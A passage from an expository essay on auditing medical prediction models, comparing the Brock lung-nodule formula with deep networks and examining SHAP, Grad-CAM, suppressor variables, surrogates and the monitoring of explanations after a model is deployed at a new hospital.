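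The size term also needs a point of comparison. The formula gives zero for a 4 mm nodule, so 4.6081 is the difference between a 19 mm nodule and a 4 mm one. The difference between a 19 mm nodule and a 10 mm one is only 1.48. Even when every coefficient is visible, an auditor can say how much size mattered only relative to a chosen reference size.

### The yardstick

In *External test of a deep learning algorithm for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk*, Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues (2025) compared the Brock model with a deep network they had trained on scans from a US trial. They tested both on scans from three European screening trials, which contained 7,614 benign and 180 malignant nodules from 4,146 people.

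| Nodules compared | Deep network, AUROC | Brock model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All, cancers found within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All, cancers found at any time in screening | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5–15 mm, cancers found within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5–15 mm, cancers found at any time in screening | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Cancers and benign nodules of matching size | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The last row suggests that the network adds something to the Brock model, a formula from 2013, but an auditor who saw only the top row would miss this. Most nodules in screening are small and benign, so a model can rank them well largely by size. When the researchers matched the nodules for size, the Brock model lost its strongest factor and did only a little better than guessing. The network still separated many of the cancers from the benign nodules, so it must have some information that the Brock model lacks.

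Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, found the same pattern in nodules that doctors at a Dutch hospital had found by chance. On the full set, the network had an AUROC of 0.89 and the Brock model 0.86, a difference that was not statistically significant. On 94 nodules matched for size, the network had an AUROC of 0.78 and the Brock model 0.58. The Brock scores were much more closely correlated with nodule size (rank correlation 0.88) than the network's scores were (0.52).

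The gap in AUROC shows that the network has extra information, but not what that information is. Dinnessen and colleagues conclude that the network draws on the form of the nodule as well as its size and location. That is the natural reading, but the network receives a 5 cm cube of the scan, which also contains the surrounding tissue and any texture left by the scanner. The comparison also put the Brock model at a slight disadvantage, since nobody had recorded spiculation and the researchers had to use a version without it. Spiculation probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because Antonissen and colleagues had that data and their Brock model still reached only 0.60. To find out whether the network is using a spiky edge or a shortcut, an auditor has to edit scans.

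The gap also depends heavily on the patients. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, puts the pooled AUROC at 0.86 for deep models and 0.79 for clinical risk models. But *Performance of lung cancer prediction models* (Li, 2025) tested eight models on nine groups of patients and found that none was best overall. Sybil, the network from the nodule-removal audit, beat the Brock model by 0.879 to 0.789 on nodules from the US trial that had also supplied its training scans, but lost by 0.606 to 0.662 in a group of 131 patients with cancers and benign nodules matched for size. A vendor who quotes a lead over the Brock model should therefore say which patients it comes from, and a hospital would do better to measure the lead on its own patients.

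Subgroup comparisons need the same care. *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules* reports AUROCs of 0.92 for a different deep network and 0.88 for the Brock model, a significant difference. Among patients with emphysema, the AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.88, and the difference was not significant. The gap is nearly the same and the group is smaller, so this result does not show that the network's advantage disappears in emphysema.

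A transparent model used as a benchmark can also look worse than it is if doctors apply it to the wrong patients. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, 51 of 130 people who were later diagnosed with lung cancer had Brock scores below 10%, the level at which British guidelines recommend further investigation. But the scores came from each patient's second available scan, and under Australian rules, radiologists should not use the model when an earlier scan is available, because it does not account for nodule growth.

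### When the two models disagree about a patient

The network gave the 50-year-old woman a 4.7% risk of cancer, while the Brock model gave her 32.7%. The table shows that most of the 32.7% came from the size of the nodule. The network evidently gave less weight to size or found something reassuring that outweighed it, but the two scores can't show which.

Disagreements are still a good way to choose scans for closer study. An auditor who sorts a hospital's scans by the difference between the two scores will find the cases where the network's extra information mattered most, and can then edit those scans to learn what that information was. The auditor should include the network's mistakes. The network was nearer the truth in all three of RSNA's published examples, so they are a poor sample for an audit.

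Agreement between the network and a transparent model gives little reassurance, because they can both be wrong, especially if both are responding to nodule size. Dinnessen and colleagues show a benign nodule in an 81-year-old woman that scored 17% on the network and 21% on the Brock model.

### Testing explanation methods on a model with known reasons

Explanations of opaque models are hard to check because nobody can see how the model weighs each factor. A transparent model's weights are visible, so it can be used to test an explanation method. In this white-box check, the tester lets the method query the transparent model as if it were opaque, then compares the resulting attributions with the real terms in the equation.

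Suppose the tester runs SHAP on the Brock model for the patient in the table and supplies her blood pressure as a tenth input. Blood pressure is not in the equation, so its attribution should be zero. Emphysema has a weight of 0.2953, but SHAP compares each patient with an average over a reference group. If 40% of that group has emphysema and the software treats the factors as independent, the correct attribution for emphysema is 0.2953 × (1 − 0.4), or about 0.177. The tester has to work out the correct answer from the method's own definition, because otherwise a sound method will seem to fail.

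Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way when they introduced it. They trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten features for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

Failing the check is more informative than passing it. If a method explains a sum of nine terms incorrectly, nobody should trust it on a network with 121 layers. But a method that explains the sum correctly may still fail on the network, where the effect of one image patch can depend on hundreds of others.

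Another kind of test bed has known answers in the data instead of the model. The images in *XAI-TRIS* (2023) contain tetrominoes, the shapes from Tetris, and only the shape determines the label, so the tester knows which pixels carry information about the label. *XAI-TRIS* also describes earlier experiments with linear models, in which popular explanation methods gave a significant share of the importance to features unrelated to the label.

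A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If a linear model puts weight on an irrelevant feature, a method that reports the weight describes the model correctly, but a doctor who takes the weight to mean that the feature is medically relevant will be misled. Such a weight can be justified in a well-trained model.

### A large weight on something unrelated to the disease

Suppose a scanner produces two measurements. The first is $x_1 = s + n$, where $s$ is the signal from the disease and $n$ is noise from the scanner. The second is $x_2 = n$, perhaps taken from the empty air beside the patient. The signal and the noise are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The best possible predictor of $s$ is

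$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + n) - n = s,$$

which makes no errors at all. It gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, as large as the weight on $x_1$, even though $x_2$ on its own is useless for telling who is ill.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model will give age a weight to correct the blood pressure reading. Someone who reads that weight as a fact about the disease will wrongly conclude that age affects the risk.

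A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. Wilming (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describes cases where its weight is more than twice that of the informative feature. In the scanner example, this happens if the second measurement picks up the noise at 40% strength, because the model then has to multiply $x_2$ by −2.5 to cancel the noise in $x_1$.

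Haufe and colleagues report that the post hoc methods SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also give importance to suppressors. Tests that remove features do not expose the problem, because removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. They also question whether it makes sense to say that the model "uses" $x_2$, because its output, $s$, is statistically independent of $x_2$.

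They are right that a weight is not evidence of a link with the disease. But for an audit, it would be a mistake to dismiss the weight on $x_2$ as an error in the explanation, because the model's accuracy depends on it. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner on which $x_2$ no longer tracks the noise in $x_1$ but still has a variance of 1. The prediction error is now

$$(x_1 - x_2) - s = n - x_2,$$

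and since the two terms are independent, its variance is 1 + 1 = 2. At the old site it was 0. Using $x_1$ alone would give an error variance of 1, so the correction that made the model perfect now makes it worse than no correction. The weights are still 1 and −1, and an auditor who inspects them will see nothing wrong.

Haufe and colleagues describe a remedy called Pattern, which relates the model's output to each input separately. In the example, the output's covariance is 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$, so Pattern correctly shows that only $x_1$ is related to the disease. But it also hides the model's dependence on $x_2$, which the hospital with the new scanner needs to know about. An auditor should therefore look at the weights and the covariances together. A factor with a large weight and no covariance is probably a suppressor, and at a new hospital the auditor should check whether it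 still tracks whatever it was correcting for.

An intervention audit needs similar care. If the auditor changes $x_2$ in the record but not $x_1$, the score changes. If the scanner becomes noisier, both measurements change together and the score stays the same. Both results are correct, but only the second describes something that happens to patients.

### Equally accurate models with different weights

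Weights are also unreliable as reasons when factors overlap. Suppose two software packages measure the diameter of each nodule, and their measurements $a$ and $b$ are identical throughout the training data. The scores $a$, $0.5a + 0.5b$ and $3a - 2b$ are then identical for every patient in that data, so no test on it could distinguish them. But someone who reads the last formula will think that a large diameter on the second package is reassuring. If a software update makes the packages disagree, so that $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1 for some patient, the three scores become 2, 1.5 and 4.

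Real factors seldom match perfectly, so the data usually favour one set of weights, but often only slightly. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) provides a clinical example. In their system, HACHI, an AI agent reads clinical notes and proposes yes-or-no questions about the patient. Software fits a weight to each answer, then clinicians and data scientists review the result and change the instructions for the next round. One of their models predicts whether a child who comes to the emergency department after a blow to the head has a traumatic brain injury.

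The models from the second and third rounds each used five factors and had an AUROC of 0.90, but they shared only one factor, loss of consciousness. The other four in the second round were a normal score on the Glasgow Coma Scale (a standard test of alertness) in a child of at least two, convulsions, altered mental status and intact cranial nerves. In the third round they were a history of mild brain injury, swelling at the back of the head, changes in vision and intact memory. The team had changed the rules for choosing factors between the rounds, so the third round did not simply repeat the second. Still, a doctor shown either list as "the reasons" for a child's risk would have received one of at least two equally accurate accounts.

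Auditors can check whether the weights are stable by refitting the model on different random samples of the patients. Feng and colleagues run their procedure several times in parallel to do this, and treat differences between the resulting models as a sign of uncertainty about which factors matter. If a factor's weight changes sign from one run to the next, nobody should offer that factor to a patient as an explanation.

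### Surrogates that match the outputs

The developer of a surrogate usually reports how often its outputs agree with those of the opaque model. But if the opaque model flags 50 nodules in every 1,000, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 95% of the time. The auditor should at least ask for the agreement on the nodules the opaque model flags.

Even if a transparent surrogate matched an opaque model's predictions perfectly, that would not show that the two models use the same factors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model gave weight to race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that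 age and criminal history correlate with race in the available data, so a surrogate could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never received it. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

The same thing could easily happen with lung nodules. If we fitted a surrogate to the deep network's scores using the Brock model's nine factors, size would get a large weight because the scores rise with size. But if large nodules tend to have denser centres, the network might be responding to that density instead. The surrogate would then predict the network's scores well for ordinary patients but fail on a small nodule with a dense centre.

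The remedy is to fit and test the surrogate on altered scans, where the factors are no longer correlated. The additive equation for Sybil was a surrogate of this kind. Its coefficients came from edits to the same scan, so they could not have resulted from a correlation between nodules and something else in the patient.

### The case for replacing the opaque model

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of opaque models. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. A transparent model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the calculation the model uses to produce its output.

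Rudin rejects the usual objection that transparent models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and laboratory values, where logistic regression often does about as well as a deep network. Rudin also argues that transparency can eventually make a model more accurate, because people who understand a model can find the faults in their data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

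HACHI is a medical example of the same process. Its first model for brain injury had an AUROC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of the model's five factors was "brain bleed", which doctors usually discover only from a CT scan, but the model was meant to help decide who needs one. The team found that many of the children had arrived from another hospital already diagnosed. Another factor, whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale at all, described the doctor's writing more than the child's condition. After the team removed the children with earlier scans and rewrote the instructions, the AUROC fell to 0.90. An opaque model trained on the same notes might also have scored 0.92, but it would have had no visible list of factors to reveal these problems.

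The final model reached an AUROC of 0.91. PECARN, the rule that hospitals most widely use for these children, reached 0.75 on the same notes. For kidney injury after surgery, a ten-factor model reached 0.73, against 0.64 to 0.66 for versions of an established score. These are large improvements, but all the patients came from one academic medical centre. PECARN's designers also wanted it to miss as few injuries as possible, not to maximize its AUROC. Feng and colleagues compared HACHI with other transparent scores and with lists of factors drawn up in a single sitting, but not with an opaque network that reads the notes directly. The results therefore do not show that a transparent model predicts as well as an opaque one.

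HACHI also shows how easily people can make weights look plausible. In the second round, a normal coma score raised the predicted risk of brain injury. The team considered this implausible, and from then on required the sign of each new weight to match the one a language model predicted from its medical knowledge. The AUROC stayed at 0.90, so the rule did no visible harm. But because the rule guarantees plausible signs, an auditor can no longer count them as evidence in the model's favour. The first model had relied on whether a note mentioned the coma scale, and the implausible weight may have been a useful clue that the second was picking up the same note-writing habit in another form.

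In the best-known case of an alarming weight, Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how models had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. Doctors could see the asthma term in Caruana's transparent model and remove it. No statistical test would have flagged the term, because it was accurate, so spotting the problem required knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

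### When the opaque model is more accurate

Opaque models are hardest to replace when they read images, because a doctor can't attach a meaningful weight to a pixel. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains there, but believes developers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. For example, Alina Barnett and colleagues designed a network in 2021 that compares the edge of a breast mass with stored examples and bases its estimate of malignancy on those comparisons. They reported accuracy comparable to that of opaque networks. AsymMirai, from 2024, simplifies Mirai, an opaque model that predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer. It keeps Mirai's early layers but bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breasts. Its AUROC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years,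 against 0.71.

In return for the loss of 0.05, a radiologist can check whether the two breasts differ where AsymMirai marks a difference. Neither model is fully transparent, because both still measure similarity with a network's internal features. HACHI is also partly opaque during development, when a language model answers the yes-or-no questions, although clinicians could answer them at the bedside.

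*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but reports that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, meaning how few factors the model uses. Clinicians can take in only a few factors at once, so the transparent models that are easiest for them to use are also the most likely to lose accuracy.

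The lung nodules show how much that loss can matter. For nodules of 5 to 15 mm, Antonissen and colleagues set each model's threshold low enough to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year. The deep network then classed 68.1% of the benign nodules as low risk, and the Brock model 47.4%. For every 1,000 benign nodules, the opaque model would spare about 207 more from being flagged. (A hospital could not count on exactly this result, because the threshold depends on the single lowest-scoring cancer in the data, which nobody knows in advance.)

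Transparent scores also depend on people to supply their inputs. Rudin warns that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if 1% of entries contain a typing error, most defendants' forms will contain at least one. In radiology, this argument favours the opaque model, because the deep network takes the scan itself as input, whereas the Brock model needs someone to measure the nodule and judge whether its edge is spiculated (spiky). Dinnessen and colleagues note that readers often disagree about spiculation.

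A less accurate transparent model can still serve patients better when its users have relevant information that the model leaves out. A radiologist who learns that a patient worked with asbestos can see that the Brock model has no term for asbestos and treat the risk as higher than the score indicates. With the deep network, the radiologist cannot tell whether asbestos damage elsewhere in the input image has already raised the score, and so may count the exposure twice or not at all. Rudin makes the same point about judges, who may not realize that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime.

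The percentage must be accurate, as well as the ranking, if doctors act on it. Dinnessen and colleagues simulated everyday practice, with 1.1% of nodules malignant, and found that about 5% of the nodules the network scored at around 25% were cancers. A hospital can correct this by rescaling the scores, without understanding the network, but only if it has followed enough patients to know that the scores are too high.

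Whether a readable model is worth the lost accuracy therefore depends on the patients. Across everyone in the European trials, the Brock model's AUROC for cancers found at any time was 0.93 and the network's was 0.94, so a hospital would lose little by choosing the Brock model, which it can read. For the medium-sized nodules that doctors find hardest to judge, the Brock model would raise roughly 200 more false alarms per 1,000 benign nodules, and it is hard to see how a readable equation could make up for that.

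## What happens to explanations when a model moves to a new hospital?

When another hospital installs a model, whether the Brock equation or a 121-layer network, the model's weights stay the same, but the patients, scanners and doctors' habits are different.

Explanations can mislead people at a new hospital. A heatmap may stay on the chest, where radiologists expect it, even as the network makes more mistakes. It may also change without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the chest network can recognize a pneumothorax from either a drain or the edge of the lung. At a hospital where doctors order the X-ray before they put in the drain, the heat would move to the lung edge, and the network could still be right. SHAP compares each patient with a reference group, which may not resemble the new hospital's patients. And if one hospital learns to distrust flags with a certain kind of heatmap because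 they are usually wrong there, a second hospital that adopts the same rule may end up distrusting correct flags.

### A plausible map from a failing network

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from two imaging centres. In one training set, 90% of the X-rays showing an enlarged heart came from the first centre and most of those from healthy patients came from the second, so a network could do well by recognizing the centre. These networks averaged an AUROC of 0.70 on test X-rays with the opposite pattern, compared with 0.93 for networks trained and tested on sets in which both centres supplied equal shares of sick and healthy patients.

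The heatmaps showed little sign of such a large gap. The researchers measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with a circle covering the middle of the film but not its edges, and the average overlap fell only from 0.48 to 0.40. Averaged over 500 films, the heatmaps of the less accurate networks did show more heat on the shoulder, but a hospital would have no second set of networks to compare them with.

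Viviano and colleagues also tried to make the networks ignore the edges of the film. One training method raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.62 but the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.73. Scrambling the edges of the training films produced a higher AUROC, 0.77, with an overlap of 0.38. The researchers had believed that good heatmaps and good performance on new data went together, but they came to doubt it. They caution that their samples were small and that they had made the differences between training and test films unusually large.

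### One patient, two reference groups

Suppose a transparent risk score adds 0.05 to the log odds of a disease for each year of age. If the factors in a linear model are independent, the SHAP value of factor $i$ is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the mean of the reference group:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

The SHAP value for age is 0.05 × (60 − 48) = +0.60 for a 60-year-old when the reference group has a mean age of 48. It is 0.05 × (60 − 62) = −0.10 when the reference group has a mean age of 62. The model, the patient and the predicted risk are the same, but age seems to raise the risk in the first explanation and lower it in the second.

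Both values are correct because SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the reference group's average score. The older group's average is higher by 0.05 × 14 = 0.70, which is the gap between +0.60 and −0.10. A 14-year difference between hospitals is realistic, since two of the film collections in the study described next have median patient ages of 48 and 62.

If the vendor's software keeps a reference group from the training hospital, a clinician at a new hospital may see a SHAP value of +0.60 for age and tell a patient that age is raising their risk, even though the patient is younger than most people treated at the new hospital. If the new hospital replaces the reference group with its own patients, the explanations will change while every prediction stays the same. A SHAP value is hard to interpret unless the software shows which patients it used for comparison.

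Some developers use SHAP to check whether a model is suitable for new patients. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* describes applying it to patients from outside hospitals to assess whether the model's reasoning transferred. But the model applies the same formula everywhere, so similar SHAP values at two hospitals mainly show that the patients are similar. Checking whether the formula is right for the new patients requires data on their outcomes.

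### A test at three sites

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026) examined whether heatmaps can show which of a network's outputs are wrong. The researchers trained a convolutional network, with the same 121-layer design as the Stanford chest network, and a vision transformer on films from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 films from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam, which they treated as one site.

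Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings per film. Panels of three or five radiologists had agreed on the labels for the Stanford and Hanoi films. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so those labels contain more errors.

For each heatmap, the researchers calculated the anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the heat inside the chest divided by the share of the film the chest covers. If the chest covers 60% of the film and contains 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A map with the same heat everywhere has an enrichment of 1.

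They specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

- Heatmaps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Wrong flags would have less concentrated heatmaps than correct flags.
- Adding enrichment to the network's confidence would make it easier to pick out wrong decisions at a new hospital.

### Rankings held up but thresholds did not

Both networks still ranked patients well. On the findings shared with Stanford, the convolutional network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824. On those shared with Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps only because the labels there were better.

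The thresholds the researchers had chosen on NIH films worked far less well at Stanford. At the same threshold, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it flagged one of the 121 films with oedema. The transformer flagged none. The convolutional network's AUROC for oedema at Stanford was still 0.83, but nearly all its scores were below the threshold. A Grad-CAM heatmap can't reveal this problem, because its calculation doesn't use the threshold. A hospital can fix the problem by choosing a new threshold on labelled local films.

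The heatmaps were also worse than radiologists at locating disease. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline drawn by other radiologists at a rate of 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer. The radiologists' rate was 0.888.

The first hypothesis was partly right. The convolutional network's heatmaps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. AUROC rose in Hanoi, so the less concentrated heatmaps there did not mean that the network was ranking patients worse. The transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. When the researchers pooled all findings, the convolutional network's heatmaps appeared unchanged because the network flagged a different mix of findings at each site.

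### Which flags were wrong?

Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the network and the site, so a way to recognize them would have been useful. The table gives the AUROC of each score for separating the convolutional network's correct flags, which are the positive cases, from its wrong ones. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and the threshold, and mirror agreement is how little the output changes when software flips the film left to right.

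| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence and mirror agreement | 0.646 | 0.625 | 0.669 |
| Confidence, mirror agreement and enrichment | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.646 |

At the NIH and Stanford, enrichment did no better than guessing, because heat was as concentrated on the chest for wrong flags as for correct ones. In Hanoi, enrichment was informative, but less so than confidence. Adding it to the other two scores hardly helped at the NIH and worsened the result in Hanoi. For flags, the largest gain with either network at any site was 0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011.

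The loss in Hanoi came from a formula that the researchers had fitted at the NIH to combine the three scores. Among NIH flags with similar confidence and mirror agreement, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the formula rated them as less reliable. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right, so the formula marked down correct flags too much and wrong ones too little. On a sample of films, enrichment calculated from LIME and SHAP maps also became more informative in Hanoi, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM. Refitting the formula with Hanoi's labels corrected the direction of the adjustment for heatmap concentration but still gave no clear improvement.

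Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. At the NIH, the median enrichment was 1.94 for enlarged-heart flags and 1.44 for infiltration flags, which mark hazy areas in the lung. Suppose one hospital's enlarged-heart flags are mostly right and its infiltration flags are mostly wrong. Correct flags will then tend to have higher enrichment than mistaken ones, even if enrichment is useless for judging either finding on its own. At a hospital where the reverse is true, mistaken flags will tend to have higher enrichment. The results fit this account, because within a single finding, using enrichment to tell correct flags from mistaken ones was typically close to guessing at both the NIH and Hanoi.

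Confidence was a modest guide to which flags were wrong, but a more reliable one than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the more confident half and 50.3% of the half with the highest enrichment.

### Why a class activation map only rearranges the score

For networks like the convolutional one, there is a mathematical reason not to treat the heatmap as a second opinion on the score. The network's last stack of feature maps has $Z = 100$ positions in a 10 × 10 grid. To score finding $c$, the network averages each feature map $A^k$ over those positions, multiplies the average by a weight $w^c_k$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b^c$:

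$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

A class activation map, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, applies the same weights at each position separately:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

Adding up this map over all positions and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = Z\,(y^c - b^c)$$

The score is therefore the total of the map, apart from the constants $Z$ and $b^c$. For example, suppose a map has four positions, with values of 6, 2, 0 and −4, and $b^c$ is −0.5. The values add up to 4 and average 1, so the score is 0.5. Swapping the 6 and the −4 would change the map but not the score.

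Grad-CAM produces nearly the same map. Raising any value of $A^k$ slightly changes the score by $w^c_k/Z$ times the increase, so the average gradient $\alpha^c_k$ is $w^c_k/Z$. Its map is therefore the class activation map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero. In the example, a radiologist would see the 6 and the 2 but not the −4 that cancelled half of their total.

Under this identity, the score fixes the heatmap's total but not where the heat lies, so the identity does not prove that heatmaps are useless for detecting errors. For flags, enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence. The experiment showed that the location carried little information about errors. The researchers' explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from something that looks like strong evidence of disease, and this usually lies in the chest too. The transformer lacks the averaging step, so the identity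 does not apply to it, but its heatmaps were no better at revealing wrong flags.

### Missed findings and untested heatmap features

Enrichment was more informative for findings that the convolutional network had failed to flag. These missed findings tended to have more concentrated heatmaps than true negatives, probably because the network had detected some evidence of disease but not enough to cross the threshold. The network's confidence scores already captured most of this information, since such cases score just below the threshold.

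Enrichment improved the detection of missed findings after the researchers refitted the formula with local labels. The AUROC for separating missed findings from true negatives rose by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi for the convolutional network, and by 0.052 at Stanford for the transformer. The researchers added these analyses after the planned ones and treat them as exploratory. A hospital would need labelled local films to get the same benefit, but it would gain more by using them to correct a threshold that misses 120 of 121 cases of oedema.

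Enrichment is also a crude summary of a heatmap, because a map centred on a chest drain or on the healthy lung can score as well as one centred on the pneumothorax. A measure that distinguished these maps might catch more errors, and so might a radiologist, but the researchers did not run a study with radiologists. Their results are strong evidence against an automatic check that the heat lies in the chest, but weaker evidence against other uses of heatmaps at a new hospital.

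### Can changes in explanations warn of a shift?

Explanations compared across many patients might show that something has changed, even if no single explanation reveals an error. Such a warning would help hospitals because they often lack the confirmed diagnoses needed to measure accuracy, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, applied this idea to emergency department admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

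*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general method for tabular data. It calculates SHAP values for the old and new cases, then trains a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If that classifier's AUROC is about 0.5, the explanations have not detectably changed. If it is higher, the classifier's weights show which factors are responsible for the change.

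Monitoring SHAP values has an advantage over monitoring the inputs alone, because SHAP values reflect how much the model uses each input. In mid-2023, a monitoring system at the health provider Clalit detected a shift in the results of a blood test used by a model that predicts hospitalization. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) notes that such a shift could have affected the final score if the feature had been more important. In the linear formula, a change in the average value of a factor changes its average SHAP value by the weight times that change, so a shift in a factor with no weight would not raise an alarm. The reference group has to stay fixed, because if the software recalculates the means from the new patients, every average SHAP value returns to zero.

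SHAP values can also change when the distribution of predictions does not. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two inputs. In the training data, the first input lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The sums have the same distribution, so someone who monitored only the predictions would not notice the change. The SHAP values of both inputs, however, have shifted.

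No monitor based only on explanations can detect a change in how the inputs relate to the disease, known as concept shift. SHAP values depend on the model and the patients' data, not on who turns out to be ill. If each year of age now adds 0.02 to the true log odds instead of 0.05, the model's predictions become wrong while its SHAP values stay the same. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method cannot predict a loss of accuracy. Their method would probably also miss the new scanner that made the suppressor variable harmful, because their second classifier is linear and the average SHAP values would not change.

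They left open the question of using their method on images. The changes in enrichment at Stanford and Hanoi suggest that heatmaps change when a model moves to a new hospital. But an alarm based on heatmaps would have gone off in Hanoi, even though the convolutional network ranked patients better there than before.

Explanations can also stay the same while accuracy falls. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added random noise to several non-medical datasets and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. On an artificial dataset, one model's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 while its five most important features kept the same order. In another test, the order of the top features changed although the AUROC barely fell.

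Zafar and colleagues recommend combining SHAP with several other monitors and issuing an audit alert if any of them detects a change. Their system issued an alert in all 22 tests, including one in which the AUROC had not fallen. Every test used altered data or data from a different period, so the results do not show whether the system can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

### When explanations change before accuracy falls

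A change in explanations is most useful if it comes early enough for someone to act. This could happen if a model can use either of two sources of evidence, like the chest network that can use the drain or the lung edge. As drains became rarer, its heatmaps would change first, and its accuracy would fall only if something later obscured the lung edge too.

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested this idea on networks that classify graphs, which are data made of points and the links between them. A network could recognize a positive case from either of two patterns. The researchers gradually removed one pattern and then weakened the other. They recorded when the explanations changed and when the network's set of possible answers no longer included the right answer as often as promised.

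In these runs, the explanations changed a median of 13 time steps before the failure. The lead depended on whether the network had learned to use both patterns. Eighteen of the 30 networks could still classify well without the first pattern, and their median lead was 29 steps. For the other 12, the alarm typically came after the failure, both in this test and in similar ones.

There was no early warning when both patterns disappeared at once. Installing a model at a new hospital is also a sudden change, so this kind of monitor seems better suited to gradual changes within one hospital. The main signal also didn't trigger in any of the 30 runs where a change in the graphs' background caused the failure. Monitoring the graphs directly detected nearly all of those failures and gave comparable early warnings in other cases, but it was more prone to false alarms.

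A hospital can also monitor the model's confidence, which is simpler. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) concludes that indicators based on a model's outputs are more sensitive to falling performance and reflect it more directly. That fits the results from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, where confidence was also the better guide to individual errors.

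### Finding out why accuracy fell

A hospital that knows something has changed still has to find the cause. *ShapShift* (2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction among changes in subgroups of the people it scores. This can be informative, but the average may rise for good reasons, such as patients arriving sicker.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, instead divided the loss of accuracy by cause. Their networks outlined brain lesions on MRI scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres. Seven experts drew the reference outlines. Accuracy was measured by the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The score could fall because the new centre's scanners produced different images or because its experts drew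 lesions differently. In the second case, the network might be processing scans exactly as before, and only the reference outlines would have changed.

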